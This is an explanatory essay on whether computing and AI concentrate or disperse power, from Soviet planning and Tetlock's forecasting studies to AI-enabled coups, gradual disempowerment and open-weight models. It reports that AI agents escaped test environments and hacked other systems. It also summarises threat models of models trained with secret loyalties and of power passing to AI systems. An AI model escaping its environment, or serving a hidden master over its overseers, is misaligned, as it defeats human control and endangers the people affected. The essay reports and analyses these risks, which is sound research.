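A central register does not produce a police state by itself. Denmark gave every resident a number in a national register in 1968, the year the American plan failed, and its agencies use the number to match their records. This has made Danish taxes hard to evade, and Denmark is still one of the freest countries in the world.

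### Planning by computer in the Soviet Union and Chile

Soviet engineers hoped for the central control that Americans feared. A planned economy has to decide how much of each product to make, when making each one uses up others. With n products this gives n equations, and solving them directly takes about n³/3 multiplications. A fast Soviet computer of the late 1960s, doing about a million operations a second, would have needed around four days for 10,000 products. For 12 million products, a figure that the economist Alec Nove cited for the Soviet economy, it would have needed about 18 million years. (Today's fastest machines could do it in roughly ten minutes. Planners could also have used shortcuts, since most products need few inputs.)

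From 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov designed a network to link a centre in Moscow with about 200 regional centres and 20,000 terminals. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might be running whole industries with self-teaching computers. But in October 1970 the Politburo declined to fund the full network. Benjamin Peters, a historian of the project, blames rivalry between the ministries that would have had to share it. The ministries built separate systems, many of them incompatible.

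Faster computers would not have corrected the misleading data from Soviet factories. Managers understated what they could produce and hoarded materials because a good year brought a higher target the next year.

In 1971 Salvador Allende's government in Chile, which had taken over hundreds of companies, hired the British consultant Stafford Beer to help manage them. His Project Cybersyn used telex machines to send factories' figures to a computer in Santiago, which checked them for unusual changes. Because Beer did not want the capital to decide everything, a factory's managers had a set time to solve a problem before the system alerted the level above. During a strike by lorry owners in October 1972, the telex network helped the government direct the lorries it still had. The full system was unfinished when the army overthrew Allende in September 1973.

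### Middle managers

American companies tried out computers far more thoroughly than either planned economy. In "Management in the 1980's", a 1958 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that large companies would recentralise. Top managers would use computers to take back planning, and many middle managers would be moved down to routine work with less status and pay.

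For the next three decades the opposite seemed to be happening. *Slimming Management's Midriff*, a chapter by Peter Drucker, reported that in many companies middle management had grown three or four times faster than sales. In 1988 Drucker made a similar forecast himself, expecting the typical large business to have no more than a third as many managers in twenty years. Large American companies did cut some layers of management in the 1990s, but the country had more managers in 2008 than in 1988.

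*The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) reviewed sixteen studies, of which seven pointed to fewer middle managers and nine to more. Whisler's study of 19 insurance companies supported his forecast, but a shoe manufacturer cut its clerical staff by 17 per cent after computerising and increased its managers by more than 22 per cent. The best clue to why the results differed comes from a study of 110 New Jersey factories, where decisions tended to move down to plants that had their own computers and up to head office when the computers were there.

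Pinsonneault and Kraemer concluded that the effect of computers on middle management depends largely on who controls them, because top managers use them to replace middle managers and middle managers use them to expand their own ranks. This is plausible, but they built the theory from the same studies it explains and then tested it on only one company, a gas distributor.

| Forecast | Did the technology arrive? | Did people use it as predicted? | Did the centre gain the power? | By the date given? |
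|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orwell: screens that watch people at home | Yes | Partly; people buy the devices themselves | Largely in Xinjiang, much less in democracies | No |
| Critics of the data bank: one government file on each American | Yes | No, Congress stopped it | Partly, by matching separate files | No date |
| Westin: transactions reveal a person's life | Yes | Yes, but companies hold most of the records | Partly, often through those companies | No date, but not by 1972 |
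| Leavitt and Whisler: computers recentralise companies | Yes | Yes | In some companies; others decentralised | No |
| Schlesinger: computers run Soviet industries | No | No | No | No |
| Beer: live reports from Chile's factories | In part | In part | Briefly, during the strike | The coup came first |

### Tools that inform and tools that connect

The mixed results for companies make more sense if computers can both centralize decisions and spread them out. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues illustrate both effects in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2013). An ambassador once decided questions of war and peace because asking the capital took weeks, but easier communication reduced the job to passing on messages. A nurse with a good database, however, can now treat patients who once needed a doctor.

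They put this into a model in which workers learn to solve the most common problems and ask a manager about the rest. It pays a worker to keep learning until the next problem is so rare that asking is cheaper:

f(z) = a / (h·(a + w))

- **z** is the share of the range of problems that the worker learns, starting with the most common.
- **f(z)** is how common the last of these problems is. It falls as z rises.
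- **a** is the cost of learning the whole range.
- **h** is the share of a manager's time that a worker would take up by asking about everything.
- **w** is the manager's wage.

Suppose a is 0.3 and w is 0.6, both as fractions of a worker's output, h is 0.5, and f falls in a straight line to zero. Workers then solve 89 per cent of problems themselves. If better databases halve a, the cost of learning, they solve 96 per cent. If email instead halves h, the cost of asking, they solve only 56 per cent.

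To test this, interviewers telephoned plant managers in the summer of 2006 and scored their answers without their knowledge. The managers said how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. Bloom and colleagues matched the answers with records of the software each company used, which left about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. They classed company-wide databases for managers and design and production software for workers as information tools, and internal networks as communication tools.

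Plant managers with company-wide databases had more freedom, by 0.19 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants typically differ), while those with internal networks had less, by almost the same amount. Design and production software was associated with more freedom for workers and let each manager supervise more people. Networks seemed to reduce workers' freedom, but that result was not statistically significant. The number of computers per worker had no clear effect, as one would expect if computers can both increase and reduce freedom.

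These effects are modest. If 20 per cent more of the plants had adopted the databases, the average plant manager's freedom would have risen by about 0.04 of a standard deviation. Bloom and colleagues compared this with a 38 per cent rise in the share of staff with degrees.

Companies that already trusted their plant managers might also have been more likely to buy the databases. To rule this out, Bloom and colleagues used companies' distance from Walldorf, the German town where the market leader, SAP, is based, because companies nearer to it adopted such databases sooner. With this method, the estimated effect of SAP's own software was about nine times larger, but very imprecise. The result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

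The results are also easier to apply to ministries than to citizens. Headquarters can take back the freedom it gives a plant manager, so a database that shifts decisions to lower levels of a company still leaves final authority with headquarters.

### How well experts forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of political forecasters. He followed 284 experts for about twenty years and collected more than 82,000 predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Typically, an expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the experts barely beat a strategy of giving each outcome a one-third chance. They did much better than Berkeley undergraduates, but worse than the simple assumption that the recent past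 would continue. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events experts called 90 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*).

Tetlock found that experts who explained the world with one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs, made worse forecasts than those who drew on many, whom he called foxes. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds 59 per cent as much as probability theory required, and hedgehogs only 19 per cent. Most of the famous forecasts that computers would strengthen or weaken the state are of the hedgehog kind.

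Tetlock also asked about the break-up of Canada, which Davidson and Rees-Mogg thought was only a matter of time. When he split the question into detailed scenarios, the experts' probabilities added up to 1.58 on average instead of 1. Detail made each story seem likelier, which may be part of the appeal of books like *The Sovereign Individual*. Still, someone who thought the risk was serious in 1997 may have been right even though Canada has survived, because a 2 per cent chance of break-up each year amounts to about 40 per cent over 25 years (1 − 0.98²⁵).

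In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think.

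Forecasts of technology itself seem to be more accurate, at least for computers. In 2002 Richard Albright reported on 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Judges thought fewer than half had arrived in time, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. This fits the record of May and Negroponte, who predicted the technology better than its political effects.

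Most old forecasts are too vague to score. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives the example of a 1964 prediction that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and researchers rarely have a simple rule to compare the forecasts with. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of long-range technology forecasts to avoid these problems, but found it hard to learn much from that study either.

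### Which forecasts people remember

Muehlhauser observed that people who argue about forecasting usually pick examples that suit them. New Statesman (2016) collected the worst predictions about the internet. Admirers of *The Sovereign Individual* quote its passages on digital money and skip those on Canada. Even when people aren't choosing examples to suit an argument, confident forecasters get more attention, and Tetlock found that they are less accurate on average.

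This can greatly distort the record. Suppose that 60 per cent of 900 cautious forecasts and 10 per cent of 100 bold ones are right, or 55 per cent overall. If historians remember half the bold forecasts and 2 per cent of the cautious ones, only about 23 per cent of the forecasts they discuss will be right.

Counting only the forecasts that came true makes forecasters look more accurate than they were. *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures* (Zannetos and Sertel, 1970) describes "a full spectrum of arguments" in the literature on computers and organisations, so someone was bound to be right whatever happened.

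The best remedy so far is Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, which contains more than 4,200 statements by 1,000 people from 1990 to 1995. In 2003 Janna Anderson and 65 students gathered them from nearly 500 publications, recording every prediction they came across, whether hopeful or fearful. *Imagining the Internet* (Anderson, 2005) describes people who thought the network threatened privacy, free speech and even free will.

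The compilers did not judge which predictions were right because they thought it was too early for most of them, but enough time has now passed. Researchers could draw 200 predictions at random, remove the names, and ask judges to apply the four tests. That would measure the share of correct forecasts in the archive to within about 7 percentage points. It would also avoid the hindsight in Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020), which compared experts' earlier forecasts for 2020 with what happened on only eight trends its editors had chosen.

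A random sample would still have the archive's own biases. According to Elon University, Negroponte and Bill Gates are slightly over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions. The students also started from a list of 200 "Internet personalities" drawn up in 2003, when it was already clear who had become important. The archive's date range also leaves out Westin, Leavitt and Whisler, May's manifesto and *The Sovereign Individual*.

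## Forecasts that AI will concentrate power

Peter Thiel, an early backer of seasteading and of Próspera, gave the old forecast that technology would centralise control its best-known recent form. He debated Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, at Stanford University on 31 January 2018 (Stanford News, *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics*, 2018). According to the technology site CTOvision, Thiel said, "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist." He thought that cryptocurrency decentralises power and AI centralises it.

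"Communist" is an odd word for an industry led by private American companies, and the Soviet engineers who wanted to plan an economy by computer never got their network. Cryptocurrency has also become less libertarian, since a BlackRock fund and the American government are now among the largest holders of bitcoin. But many researchers share the claim that AI will concentrate power. They cite the cost of the technology, the people it might replace, the taxes those people pay, and the surveillance it makes possible. The power could end up with a state, a company, a small group or, in the bleakest forecasts, no person at all.

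### What the strongest models cost

Training an AI model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Suppose training costs $1 billion. A company with 200 million customers has to recover $5 from each, while a company with one million has to recover $1,000. The larger company can charge less, or spend more on its next model. The fixed cost of training favours large companies, as the fixed cost of government favours large countries in Alesina and Spolaore's work.

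The computers that AI needs are also concentrated in a few countries. According to Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster capacity in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models. The EU, India, Japan and the Gulf states hope to lead in some part of the industry, such as chips or energy, but Segal is unsure whether they can become independent of the United States and China.

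Companies gain power first because they pay for the leading AI models, whereas governments paid for much of the early work on nuclear physics, space flight and the internet. Segal compares the $3.3 billion that Washington invested in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the private figure includes money for things other than research and the public figure leaves out Pentagon spending, but the gap is still very large.

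The companies also keep their best models to themselves, at least for a time. In October 2026 Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that OpenAI had posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that month. Regulators and rivals therefore cannot be sure how far ahead a leading laboratory is. Segal warns that followers may never catch up if models speed up the building of their successors, though open-weight models and falling prices make catching up easier.

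Segal quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who thinks that technology companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space. A company can cut off a customer, as Microsoft did with Nayara, and Segal thinks AI companies could do the same to weak states in a dispute over tax or content. But calling this sovereignty stretches the word, because the companies' data centres stand on some government's territory and draw on its electricity grid. America's share of the world's computing capacity could therefore be a source of power for Washington as well as for the companies.

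### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Anyone who wants to seize a state needs other people to carry out orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow, but the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently capable AI could remove this check. A leader who can hand the work of soldiers, officials and engineers to machines no longer has to persuade anyone to do it. They describe three dangers:

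- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or commander deploys AI systems that obey that person instead of the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI company trains models to serve a hidden master. Governments and armies then adopt the models without knowing this.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control models that are far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

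In each case the power goes to a small group, such as a president's circle or the managers of an AI company.

A rough calculation illustrates how much refusal matters. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each is 90 per cent likely to do so. If they decide independently, all 20 obey about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). If AI takes over 15 of the posts and always obeys, the chance rises to 59 per cent (0.9⁵). Real officers watch one another, so the odds without AI would be better than 12 per cent if the coup seemed to be succeeding and worse if it seemed to be failing.

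No coup has yet depended on AI, and every army needs people. Ukraine uses drones on a huge scale but still relies on conscription. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn of a future danger, and want developers to prepare by building models that refuse to help with coups and by checking models for hidden loyalties.

If machines replace soldiers, the power to refuse orders passes to whoever writes the machines' rules. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human control. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and early in 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, even though, as Segal notes, Claude was supporting American operations in Iran. Anthropic sued, and courts gave conflicting interim rulings that spring. OpenAI announced its own agreement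 with the Pentagon within hours of President Trump's order that agencies stop using Claude, though it said its contract contained similar limits.

A company can refuse a government's order much as a soldier can, but the government can punish the company and look for another supplier. A refusal matters more when there are fewer suppliers. A concentrated industry might therefore restrain a government, but this would let a few executives decide what the government's army may do.

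### When a state no longer needs its people's taxes

Governments also need people because they tax people's work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argued that states and companies invest in ordinary people partly because they get a return, and that AI which does the same work more cheaply would end that return. Suppose a state spends $120,000 on a child's schooling, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000. If taxes take 30 per cent, the state gets back $150,000. If competition from AI halves the gain in earnings, the state gets back $75,000, less than it spent.

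Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then to cut jobs layer by layer until only the top executives remain or, in some firms, no one. Leavitt and Whisler had expected computers to shrink middle management. Drago and Laine predict that tax revenue would then come mostly from companies that make or use AI, and that those who control the companies and the state would gain.

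The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to provide poorly for their citizens. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

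This supports only half of the argument. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its people, but Oman's did not. Eibl and Hertog think such rulers spend money on their people when they feel threatened, and Oman's sultan fought a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar until the mid-1970s. If they are right, a ruler who doesn't need people's taxes is most likely to neglect them when he also has no reason to fear them. The intelligence curse then depends heavily on whether AI can police a population.

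Democracies weaken the argument further. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, yet its public services are generous. It was a democracy long before it found oil. Most pensioners no longer do taxable work, yet public pensions cost the average OECD country roughly 8 per cent of GDP. Pensioners vote, and workers expect to draw pensions themselves one day. Drago and Laine could reply that this support might not survive if most people never worked.

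These forecasts can be checked against government revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplied about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries' revenue starts to resemble that of oil states, the predicted curse is taking hold. That had not happened by 2024, when taxes on labour drove OECD countries' revenue to a record.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended the reasoning beyond tax, without assuming a greedy ruler. They note that wages have been about 60 per cent of America's national income for over a century and that consumers do about 70 per cent of its spending, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. States also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and officials use their own judgment when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues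 argue that this dependence on people has done more than voting to keep institutions useful to them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence without anyone planning it. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that let AI decide, and governments fear falling behind one another. The companies that profit from replacing workers then lobby for laws that make it easier. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little influence. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford to live. Power might pass to the AI systems themselves. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan to prevent this.

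*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that this and similar scenarios assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. The assumption is doubtful because, if most people in a country were losing their work and influence, strikes, riots and elections would probably interrupt AI development. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a state with good enough AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect.

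### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on that question comes from Chinese police departments. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined three sets of records:

1. **Unrest.** A database of news reports gave them 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.
2. **Purchases.** They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between public security agencies and companies that make facial recognition software.
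3. **Products.** They counted the new software that 7,837 such companies registered with the government.

They first tested whether unrest led officials to buy AI. For each prefecture, a unit below the province, they compared unrest in one quarter with police purchases in the next. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, or about 18 more incidents, police bought 0.20 of a standard deviation more facial recognition. That is roughly 0.7 more contracts, against an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that officials were responding to it.

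It was harder to find out whether the technology worked. Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round this. They had a program pick out the weather conditions, such as thunder and poor visibility, that predicted local unrest on days with unrest elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether the same conditions produced less unrest in places whose police already had more AI.

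A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger cut the effect of the weather on unrest by a quarter, and a larger stock of AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by about half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by banks, schools and hospitals, so differences in how rich or well run the prefectures were probably do not explain the result. The estimate of a quarter is rather imprecise, however, and in two of the four versions of the calculation it is statistically significant only at the looser 10 per cent level.

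Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and assigned a larger share of recruits to desk jobs. This modestly supports the fear that AI will replace people who might refuse orders.

Both the state and its suppliers gained. Companies that won their first police contract after a period of unrest produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Martin Beraja said the technology seemed to be effective in chilling unrest.

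Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and their data end in 2020. Surveillance did not prevent protests in November 2022, when crowds in many Chinese cities opposed the government's strict Covid rules, and within weeks the government dropped most of the rules. But surveillance did make protesting more dangerous, because police then used phone records and cameras to find some of the protesters.

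### How quickly institutions adopt AI

The best-known general objection comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argued that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools much more slowly than engineers invent them. Factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain staff. They expect law, liability and caution to slow the adoption of AI wherever mistakes would be serious. They also expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI.

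This applies most strongly to replacement and revenue, because a ruler needs soldiers until AI has spread through the whole army, and taxpayers until it has spread through the whole economy. It applies less to surveillance, which Chinese police departments bought within months of a protest, or to the cost of training, which already limits the number of leading companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is about adoption, so rapid progress in what models can do does not refute it. Adoption in software is stronger evidence against it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, observed that models could hardly write code four years earlier and now produced most of it at the leading laboratories. But programmers can easily test their work and undo mistakes, which courts and armies can rarely do. The same essay compared the slowness of political institutions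 to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree.

### Who gains from rules on AI

Governments have begun to claim power over AI companies directly. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The EU can do this without leading laboratories of its own because the companies want European customers. It is less clear how far they will comply, since X is still contesting its fine under another EU law and the American government has taken X's side.

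In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported that US Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies. Their draft would also override state AI laws, so the federal government would gain power over states such as California as well as over the companies.

In November, Amodei (2026) made a similar proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day version of this wait on itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

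The proposal had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The conservative site The Patriot Post also asked, in *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), who stood to gain most from the rules.

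The critics have a point that fixed costs fall harder on small companies. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.25 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. But Amodei's rules are for companies at the frontier, and a challenger who can already pay $1 billion to train a model would find the extra 5 per cent a minor obstacle. A compulsory wait would also hold back whichever company was ahead and give its rivals time to catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor raised a more serious worry, that trying to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands would itself concentrate power and leave society exposed if one of those few failed.

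The power to block AI training would also strengthen whoever runs the government. An official could use it against a dangerous model, or against a company that had displeased the president. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. Much would therefore depend on whether a company could appeal to a court in time for a ruling to help.

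## Forecasts that AI will disperse power

Forecasters who expect AI to disperse power often fail to distinguish the claim that AI will strengthen individuals from the claim that it will weaken states. Either can be true without the other. If a shopkeeper uses AI to contest a tax bill and the tax office uses it to check every return, both can do more and the state is no weaker. If a gang with better software than the police takes over a city, the state is weaker, but so are most of the city's residents. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected both changes to happen together. The best-known recent writers on AI are more doubtful, and one of them mainly wants to preserve the state.

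### Hammond's default scenario

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, made the most detailed forecast in three essays called *AI and Leviathan* (2023). Hammond imagines cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could get used to the loss of privacy, line their homes with lead, or create an authority to inspect everyone's glasses. An agreement not to use the glasses would fail, because each person would gain by breaking it. Hammond thinks AI is similar, because it can extract information from things that used to reveal little, such as a person's walk or the sound of typing. He concludes that liberal democracy is on a "knife edge" between a surveillance state and a collapse in which private organisations take over the work of government.

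Hammond's reasoning draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who explained the existence of companies by transaction costs, the costs of finding people to deal with, bargaining with them and checking their work. Governments regulate taxis and inspect farms partly because customers cannot easily check for themselves. If AI makes checking easy, companies can do it instead. He gives the example of New York, where taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years as Uber and Lyft grew. He describes this as a move from government by a public commission to government by platforms. But the same commission licenses Uber's drivers, and in 2018 the city froze the number of ride-hailing licences and set minimum pay for drivers.

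Hammond's scenario is unusually easy to check because he gave dates. For 2024 to 2027 he expected AI agents to leak onto the internet and infect computers. Part of this has happened, as agents have escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. He expected tax revenue to fall between 2032 and 2035, as income shifts from labour to capital and AI accountants make everyone's affairs more complicated. By the 2040s he expected some individuals to be as powerful as today's large corporations, and the United States to be a failed state apart from scattered prosperous enclaves.

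The forecasts about tax and enclaves closely resemble those in *The Sovereign Individual*, but Hammond rejects the book's politics. He traces these ideas to the Extropians, an online circle of the 1990s that included some of the pioneers of cryptocurrency, and says he was an anarchist as a teenager. He now argues that small "network states" would be vulnerable to conquest and would have to merge with their neighbours to defend themselves, eventually recreating large states as Europe's principalities did. He adds that weakening the nation state is not the same as promoting liberty, since individual rights have depended on governments strong enough to enforce them.

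Hammond also cites evidence that easier access to information can make states grow. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the American federal government from 1817 to 1905, when railways and the telegraph reached different places at different times. The bureaucracy expanded as politicians in Washington became better able to monitor distant officials.

He still expects liberal governments to lose ground, because companies adopt AI faster and constitutions restrict only the government. An American court cannot make a defendant take a lie detector test, for example, but an employer with good enough software could analyse a worker's face without asking. But governments can buy or demand the data companies collect, as the NSA did from Google and Microsoft, which weakens this argument. A later paper, *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025),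 treats a "despotic Leviathan" and an "absent Leviathan" as separate risks of AI that can match people at most work.

### Suleyman and Buterin on defence

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI division, is closer to Davidson and Rees-Mogg on violence. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), he argued that AI and synthetic biology will let small groups do what only large organisations could do before. According to a review from NDU Press (2025), he thinks these technologies are hard to contain because they have many uses, improve very fast, increasingly act on their own, and let a small actor have a disproportionate effect. He used Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that also runs schools and hospitals, as a model of what other small groups might become.

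Suleyman expects AI to concentrate and fragment power at the same time, according to Readingraphics' *Book Summary*. Both could happen, since large companies and small armed groups could each gain power at the expense of governments. But predicting both makes the forecast hard to refute, like Strange's thesis about states in retreat. Suleyman sees a stronger nation state as the best hope of containing the technology, the opposite of the remedy in *The Sovereign Individual*.

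Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to keep power dispersed without leaving people defenceless. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposed speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, provided they do not hand more power to a central authority. In his example of a future pandemic, pocket testers detect the virus in the air, filters remove much of it, and any modern hospital can make a vaccine from published instructions. When their testers warn them, enough people put on masks or stay at home to end the outbreak without a government lockdown.

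Buterin describes this as extending the values of cryptocurrency to other technologies, which places him in the cypherpunk tradition. May thought the spread of cryptography would disperse power by itself, but Buterin doubts that technology in general favours defence, and thinks people have to choose and fund the kinds that do. He warns that when attack is easy, somebody will offer to protect everyone and then stay in charge permanently. Enthusiasts who publish every tool as fast as possible could therefore bring about the concentration of power they fear.

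He also made a large concession to central control. If AI became dangerous enough, he would support equipping industrial AI chips with a component that stops them unless three international bodies all sign an approval every week. This could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Any one of the three bodies could then halt most of the world's AI, a surprising power for an advocate of decentralisation to propose. Buterin responds that the rule would treat everyone alike, with no exemption for armies, and would not affect ordinary laptops. He also thinks it would only buy time, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer can do now.

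### Models that anyone can copy

An AI model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Britain's AI Security Institute lists the benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can keep their data private, adapt the model, pay only for the computing, and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. But the developer cannot detect misuse or ban a user, people can remove the safeguards, and, as with PGP in the 1990s, nobody can recall the copies.

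In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak recalls a movement older than the cypherpunks, the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s, who wanted small, cheap machines to replace IBM's mainframes and helped to start the personal computer industry. Barak admits that AI is moving the other way, into ever larger data centres, and worries that concentration is the default. He argues that people and legislators can still choose to prevent it, and that nobody, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. Barak is more cautious than Barlow, who told governments that they had already lost.

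AISI and the research group Epoch AI have both measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*.

| Who measured | When | What they tested | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Computer security skills | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
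| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Computer security skills | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and estimated the gap at 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Hammond expected the gap to widen by 2028 to 2031. So far the measurements show no clear trend.

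### Falling prices and the value of a lead

Prices are the strongest evidence that AI is reaching more people. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about 4.7-fold two years later. Benchmarks are an imperfect measure of useful work, and companies may be selling below cost while investors cover their losses, but neither is likely to explain most of a 700-fold fall.

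*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running the leading models was rising by 3 to 18 times a year, because they are larger and do more work on each question. Someone with a small budget can therefore buy last year's best model for almost nothing, but can afford less and less use of the leading ones.

A simple example shows the difference between what people can do and how they rank against each other. In it, capability is how much useful work an AI system can do on a fixed budget, and it rises tenfold a year for everyone. Someone using an open-weight model is four months behind the leader.

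| | Leader | Open-weight user | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 46 | 2.2 times |
| In one year | 1,000 | 464 | 2.2 times |

The leader's advantage is g^(m/12), where g is the yearly growth in capability and m is the lag in months. With tenfold growth and a four-month lag, that is 10^(4/12), or about 2.2. The open-weight user can do ten times as much as a year ago but has not gained on the leader. The gap in power can grow even if the lag stays constant. If progress sped up to 100-fold a year and the lag stayed at four months, the leader's advantage would grow to about 4.6.

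For work with a fixed standard, only the absolute level of capability matters. If translating a contract reliably takes a capability of 300, the leader reaches it in a little under six months and the open-weight user four months later. After that, the leader's extra ability adds almost nothing, and a small firm in Lagos can translate contracts as well as a large one in London. The same is true of medical advice, tutoring and tax returns, and of harming a victim whose defences never improve.

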